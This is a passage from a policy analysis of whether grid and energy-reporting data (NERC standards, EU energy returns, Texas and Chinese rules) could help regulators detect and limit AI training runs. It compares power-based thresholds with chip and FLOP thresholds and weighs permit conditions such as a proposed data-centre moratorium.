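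FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued on 16 July, gave NERC until the end of the year to propose binding rules. Six days later, about 3.8 GW of data-centre demand in northern Virginia dropped off the grid. Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026) reports that this was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. The lost demand was more than two-thirds of the peak that PJM had recorded for data centres in Dominion's zone the summer before.

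The August drafts, summarised in *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), would require data-centre owners to describe the expected use of their computing equipment and update their data at least every 13 months. Owners would also have to supply whatever operating data the grid operator needs, and each site would need instruments at its grid connection to record electrical disturbances. Such recorders usually store tens of readings a second, well above the two a second that Kimpson and colleagues' method needs, although batteries could still hide the pattern. The recorders are meant to explain faults, and owners would hand over the data on request.

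The industry approved the standards in a final ballot in October (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman (2026), a Texas utility's representative, estimated in the presentation *NERC Computational Load Standards* that FERC would approve them in early 2027.

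The rules would apply to sites of at least 50 MW with a high-voltage connection. NERC had first suggested 20 MW. Brinckman gives its estimate that the higher threshold covers 86% of the 79.5 GW of data-centre demand expected by the end of 2027, which leaves out about 11 GW. Those smaller sites can still be powerful. With a PUE of 1.145 and Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, a 49 MW site would hold:

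49 MW ÷ 1.145 × 1,175 = about 50,000 H100-equivalents

### Texas, Georgia and China

Some US states collect their own data. The Texas rule on disclosing duplicate requests applies to customers of 75 MW or more, and Brinckman notes that it covers factories as well as data centres. ERCOT also has access to meter readings from individual sites, which Rosenberg and colleagues used in their study. In Georgia, the largest utility reports quarterly to the state regulator on large customers seeking a connection. Those reports mainly cover planned projects, so they are more useful to forecasters than to inspectors.

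China's Energy Conservation Law requires any organisation that uses the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of coal a year to report its energy use annually. That is about 81 GWh of electricity at China's official conversion rate, or an average draw of 9 MW. The largest AI data centres use well over this amount, so the Chinese government should have yearly figures for the organisations that run them. A foreign inspector would have no right to see these reports, and an organisation's total may combine several sites.

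### What an AI regulator would still lack

The table compares the main schemes with what a regulator would need to estimate how much training a site has done. The last row describes NERC's drafts as they stood in August.

| Scheme | Site identity | Hourly or finer readings | Chip type | Operator and tenant | Purpose of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy returns | Yes, from 500 kW | No, yearly totals | No | Operator only | No |
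| EU AI Act | No | No, one figure per model | Not required | Developer of the model | Yes, a named model |
| EIA pilots | Yes, for some sites | No, yearly totals | Some questions about servers | Operator only | Type of data centre |
| NERC's draft standards | Yes, from 50 MW | Yes, where grid operators ask | No | Owner and operator | Expected use |

None of the schemes reliably records which AI chips a site has or which tenants use them. EU rules let an operator that rents out space collect its customers' figures anonymously. A regulator could learn the total electricity use of a building with five tenants without finding out that one of them is an AI developer.

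The owner reports the site's expected purpose. Even if that report is accurate, learning that a site only trains models would cut the uncertainty in an estimate of its training only from a factor of 3.6 to 2.8. An inspector would also need to know the chip type to cut it to 1.8. The EU and the EIA could each ask about chips by adding a line to a form they already send out.

### Disclosure and confidentiality

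Maksimov argues that Congress should make the EIA's survey compulsory and require AI data centres to report their electricity use for training and inference separately. She cites the 1973 oil crisis as a precedent. The US government then relied on figures that energy companies supplied voluntarily, and it could not tell how severe the shortage was. Congress responded by setting up the agencies that became the EIA.

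Voluntary disclosure by data-centre companies is also patchy. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators in which only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company. She argues that planners who lack such data must hold expensive spare capacity or risk shortages. A compulsory survey could also improve forecasts by helping to provide measurements of how busy inference servers are, in place of Berkeley Lab's assumptions.

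Her argument is about the grid, and she suggests that the EIA could combine and anonymise the data before publishing them. That would be enough for most forecasters, but an AI regulator needs to know which site each figure belongs to.

Companies regard these figures as trade secrets, and EU law treats their release as potentially harmful to commercial interests. A rival that knew a site's yearly electricity use could see how quickly the company was expanding, and could estimate its computing capacity if it also knew which chips the site used. Information about protective equipment could help someone attack the grid. The case for secrecy is weaker for a large site's total power, which Epoch AI already estimates from satellite images. A rival could learn much more from hourly readings and the names of tenants.

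Publishing only totals does not protect a company when the total covers a single customer. In its report on forecast accuracy, PJM published a forecast of 12 MW for large customers in the zone around Baltimore but withheld the actual figure because it came from one customer. PJM also left that customer out of its total for all zones so that nobody could work out the figure by subtraction. This customer is small, but the same problem will affect some of the sites that matter most to AI oversight. A huge data centre in a rural area may account for nearly all the data-centre demand around it, and a grid operator that followed PJM's practice would publish nothing about it.

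### Could an AI regulator use these data?

Energy returns that are confidential from the public may still be available to other officials. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, which has access to every return. The regulation protects the returns by referring to laws on public access to documents, and nothing in it expressly stops one part of the Commission from showing them to another. One of its stated purposes, "planning and decision making by Member States and the Commission", is broad, but the others concern energy and sustainability, so an operator could argue that using its return to investigate a training run goes beyond what the law intended. The regulation does not provide for sharing individual returns with a foreign government or a treaty body.

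In the United States, access to companies' electricity data depends on who holds it and under what confidentiality rules. If the EIA promises companies that it will use their answers only for statistics, a federal confidentiality law forbids it to share identifiable answers for enforcement without the companies' consent, and officials who break that law can go to prison. If the EIA makes a weaker promise, other federal agencies may be able to obtain the answers. NERC has its own confidentiality rules, and even FERC, which supervises it, was due to receive only an anonymised summary of the responses to the May alert.

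A legislature could avoid most of these difficulties by letting the AI regulator demand copies of energy returns from operators. The energy agency would not have to break a promise. An operator that wanted to understate its electricity use would have to give both authorities the same false figure, and might have to explain why the figure did not match its electricity bill.

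## Should rules on AI be tied to electricity or power capacity?

A law could use the figures in an energy return to decide who it applies to, for example by imposing safety duties on every data centre above 20 MW. AI laws now set their thresholds in FLOP, and some treaty proposals also count chips. The choice matters because a developer who wants to avoid a rule has to hide or reduce whatever the rule measures.

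### Electricity, chips and FLOP compared

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) says an input to AI is easy to regulate if outsiders can detect its use, access to it can be denied, its quantity can be measured, and few companies supply it. The paper rates computing power high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent lower on each. It does not rate electricity or the FLOP that developers report, so the ratings here for those two are judgements based on the evidence on metering and detection.

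| Property | Electricity | AI chips | Reported FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable from outside | High above about 10 MW, low below | High | Low |
| Possible to withhold | Medium | High | Only by withholding chips |
| Countable | High, but a poor guide to training | High | High for the developer, low for outsiders |
| Few suppliers | Low | High | Does not apply |

A utility can refuse to connect a site, or cut off its power and stop every chip there at once. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching off a monitored site as a last resort that works even when every other check is inconclusive. But switching off a site also stops permitted work, and a utility can't do it if the site generates its own electricity. Whoever holds the chips can be more selective, refusing one customer while serving the rest.

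Electricity does worst on concentration, because gas turbines, solar farms and reactors can all supply a data centre. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each producing from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. Data centres also use less than 5% of US electricity, so nobody could ration the supply to AI by controlling power stations. By contrast, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that a regulator would have to watch.

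Rules tied to chips have weaknesses too. Tracking new chips from the factory does not locate the millions already sold, and China is building up its own production. Lawmakers also have to define an AI chip in a way that still works as ordinary graphics cards improve. The US government has already had to revise the definition in its export controls.

A FLOP count comes closest to what the rules are meant to control, since models generally become more capable with more training computation. But it measures computation a developer has done, which an inspector cannot physically locate or lock up. Sastry and colleagues add that it is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, because cheap improvements after training may change them a lot.

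Scher and Thiergart considered a treaty rule based on power, under which countries would declare every data centre above, say, 5 MW. They objected that the rule would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, most with no AI chips and some running governments' classified networks. Inspectors who got inside would still look for the chips. Scher and Thiergart accept that focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where a government has more power to demand access and less reason to expect organised deception.

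### Which thresholds could a meter check?

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models both set the threshold at 10²⁶, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It puts heavier duties on large developers, which it now defines by revenue instead of computation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Both state laws may be short-lived, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

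Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four treaty proposals, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The next table converts these and the legal thresholds into electricity use, based on the earlier figure of 91 GWh for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s.

| Training run | Who uses this threshold | Electricity | Average draw over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
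| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and Aguirre, as a ban | 910 GWh | 420 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York | 91 GWh | 42 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU; Al Ramiah, as a ban; Miotti and Aguirre, for licensing | 9.1 GWh | 4.2 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher, as a ban | 0.9 GWh | 0.4 MW |
| 10²² FLOP | Scher, for monitoring | 9 MWh | 4 kW |

A meter could give useful evidence about the first two if the run uses a large share of the site's electricity. At a 50 MW site, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would account for most of the reading. At Colossus 2, which has more than 1,200 MW of computing equipment, the same run would account for less than 4%, and the meter would show only that the operator could have carried it out. A meter could detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP only at a small site that did little else, and it could not detect smaller runs.

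Some of the proposals also limit how fast a group of chips can compute. Such limits are a better match for power, because both are rates. On H100s they convert as follows:

- 10²⁰ FLOP per second, Aguirre's ban: 101,000 chips, or 130 MW
- 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, Miotti's ban: 10,100 chips, or 13 MW
- 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, Aguirre's licensing threshold: 1,010 chips, or 1.3 MW
- 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, Miotti's licensing threshold: 101 chips, or 0.13 MW

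President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, also used 10²⁰ as the level above which companies had to report a computing cluster. Power monitoring could help enforce both bans, though with Nvidia's Blackwell chips the 13 MW falls to about 8 MW, which is below the size that satellites can reliably find. Monitoring would be of little use for the licensing thresholds, or for Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents (about 21 kW) outside monitored sites.

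A limit on power alone also doesn't restrict how long a training run can last. A 10 MW site full of H100s would pass California's threshold in just over a year, so a rule meant to cap training would have to limit energy as well.

### How a power limit weakens

Suppose that a treaty forbids any AI data centre above 10 MW. The limit stays the same, but chips do more computing per watt every year. If computation per watt grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years:

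computation allowed = computation allowed today × *g*ᵗ

Scher and Thiergart's figure for *g* is 1.6, which compounds to 4.1 over three years. A site that could hold 10,000 H100-equivalents today could therefore hold 41,000 in three years without breaking the limit. The rate may be lower. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) supports 1.4, which compounds to 2.7 over three years. The electricity needed for the same run fell by a factor of 1.7 between Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, which were announced two years apart, or about 1.3 a year.

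Better training methods weaken the limit much faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review, collects estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about three- or fourfold each year, although the highest is a guess by the head of Anthropic. Using threefold:

| Time passed | Computation in 10 MW, if *g* is 1.4 | Computation in 10 MW, if *g* is 1.6 | Including better methods, if *g* is 1.6 |
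|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 3 years | 2.7 times | 4.1 times | 111 times |
| 5 years | 5.4 times | 10.5 times | about 2,500 times |

After three years, a single permitted site could train a model as good as one that would take 111 such sites to train today. The five-year figure extrapolates two past rates a long way, and such forecasts have a poor record. A FLOP limit does not depend on chip efficiency, but better methods would still weaken it 27-fold in three years. This is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on those methods.

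The limit could be lowered each year to keep the permitted computation constant, but a law that fixed the schedule in advance would depend on a forecast of chip efficiency. Over three years, a 10 MW limit would have to fall to 2.4 MW if *g* is 1.6, or to 3.6 MW if it is 1.4. If the law assumed 1.4 and the true rate was 1.6, the limit would end up about 50% too loose, while the opposite error would make it a third too tight.

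A government could avoid needing a forecast by measuring the efficiency of the chips on sale each year and adjusting the limit to match. But then a site with old chips could break the law without adding any computing. A fair rule would have to account for which chips each site has, which would make it a rule about chips. Lowering the limit also makes it harder to enforce, because sites of 2.4 MW are hard to find. To offset better training methods as well, the limit would have to fall to about 90 kW, the power that 70 H100s draw today.

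If a government wants to supervise only the most advanced models of the day, its limit should rise instead. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train these models was doubling every year. At that rate, the limit should reach 80 MW after three years. Lawmakers have to choose between the two aims before they decide how to index the limit, since one leads to 90 kW and the other to 80 MW.

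EU law already has a form of indexing, since Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's thresholds "when necessary" to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. An automatic formula would be harder to delay, but it would be only as reliable as the trend it was based on.

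A power threshold seems better suited to deciding which companies must fill in a form than which may train a model. Requiring the form from too many companies does little harm, and companies can list their chips on it.

### Policies that depend on a forecast

Building power plants for AI requires a forecast, whereas a register of sites, an inspection or a FLOP threshold needs only information about what exists or has already happened. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a large gas plant typically takes four years and an overhead transmission line more than ten, and the latest US nuclear expansion took almost two decades. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Power planners therefore have to commit to projects before most of their future customers do.

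Relying on a power shortage to slow AI down also means forecasting that the shortage will last. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) calls energy the most immediate constraint on AI sites, and slow grid connections do delay some of them. But Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Developers are also looking for power outside the grid, and *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares their options across the United States. Even if AI's power supply stopped growing, more efficient chips would still raise the computation it supports by 40–60% a year. The shortage would also end once there were enough power plants, even if AI models were still unsafe.

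An inspectorate must hire and train people before the sites they will inspect are running. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its new powers were about to take effect in August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports. Inspecting buildings could take many more. Suppose that a country has 100 sites to inspect and needs four inspectors for every ten:

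| Yearly growth in sites | Sites after three years | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 |
| 20% | 173 | 69 |
| 50% | 338 | 135 |
| 100% | 800 | 320 |

The Bulletin recommends choices that make sense in most scenarios. If seven scenarios out of nine call for a new power plant, building it is probably a sound choice, and the utility can prepare separately for the other two. In the inspectors' case, three scenarios out of four would fully occupy a staff of about 70, so the agency could hire that many and arrange to borrow others. Counting scenarios can mislead, though, if several start from the same list of planned projects.

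Checking old forecasts against actual electricity use can show how far apart the scenarios should be. The 2007 report to Congress forecast 1.4 times the actual use three years ahead, and Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast was about 30% too low after four years. If a forecast of 338 sites were wrong by the same proportions, the true number would be between about 240 and 480. Two old forecasts of electricity use are weak evidence about errors in predicting numbers of sites, but an inspectorate that published its own forecasts and results would soon have better evidence. It should apply past errors only to forecasts that look a similar number of years ahead, which ERCOT failed to do in Texas.

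Governments can also let measured capacity trigger a decision. A law could fund a new team of inspectors each time AI data centres' metered demand rose by another gigawatt. The trigger has to come early enough for the new people or equipment to be ready in time. If consumption at AI-focused sites keeps growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, the decision has to come when demand reaches this share of the level being prepared for:

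- one year to train an inspector: 1 ÷ 1.5 = 67%
- four years to build a gas plant: 1 ÷ 1.5⁴ = 20%
- ten years to build a transmission line: 1 ÷ 1.5¹⁰ = 2%

Triggers therefore work well for staff and reporting duties. But a trigger for a transmission line would amount to a ten-year forecast, so it makes more sense to have developers share the cost if that forecast is wrong, as Ohio's tariff does.

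### Conditions on permits and connections

The best argument for rules based on electricity is that the authorities could set conditions on a large site before its chips arrive. The site needs a grid connection or a power plant, and its developer normally has to ask permission for either before then. The authorities could withhold permission until the developer agreed to name the chips and tenants, admit inspectors, and fit meters between the batteries and the chips. The regulator would then learn what a utility's meter cannot show, and would not have to search for the site because the developer would have come to the authorities.

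Ireland already sets demanding conditions on data centres for reasons other than regulating AI. Their share of its electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and new ones must provide generation or storage to match the maximum power they request, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues for tying approvals to caps on total electricity use as well, mainly for environmental reasons.

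In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a rule that uses power capacity partly for the sake of AI safety. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on several matters, including federal approval of AI products before release. It covers any site used for AI "at scale", and any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack. Two servers with eight H100s each would need slightly more than 20 kW, so the test identifies AI equipment fairly well without anyone having to prove what a site does. The Energy Department could inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported in March that the bill was unlikely to advance, though Representative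 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

Conditions attached only to grid connections would give developers another reason to generate their own electricity. Governments could close most of this loophole for law-abiding companies by attaching the same conditions to building permits and permits for large generators.

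Rules tied to power capacity are harder to apply to existing sites. An operator who replaces H100s with Blackwell chips gets about 1.7 times as much computing from the same connection and may not need anyone's permission. Sanders's bill deals with this by covering upgrades. It also counts adjacent or connected sites under common control as one, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting a large data centre into neighbouring buildings. But a company could still build five separate 19 MW sites in different states. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, they would together hold nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents. The bill's broader test, whether a site is used for AI at scale, might cover them, but the government would then have to show what the chips were used for.

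Developers could also move abroad, so the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. Even this proposal therefore relies on controlling chips where the power supply is outside American jurisdiction.

Sastry and colleagues report critics' warning that licensing for AI could keep out competitors and let large companies capture the regulator. Connection conditions could do the same, since a company that builds dozens of sites can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork more easily than a newcomer can. A developer refused a connection on grounds of AI safety would also have a good case in court unless the legislature had passed a law allowing the refusal, because utility regulators' powers generally cover prices and reliability.
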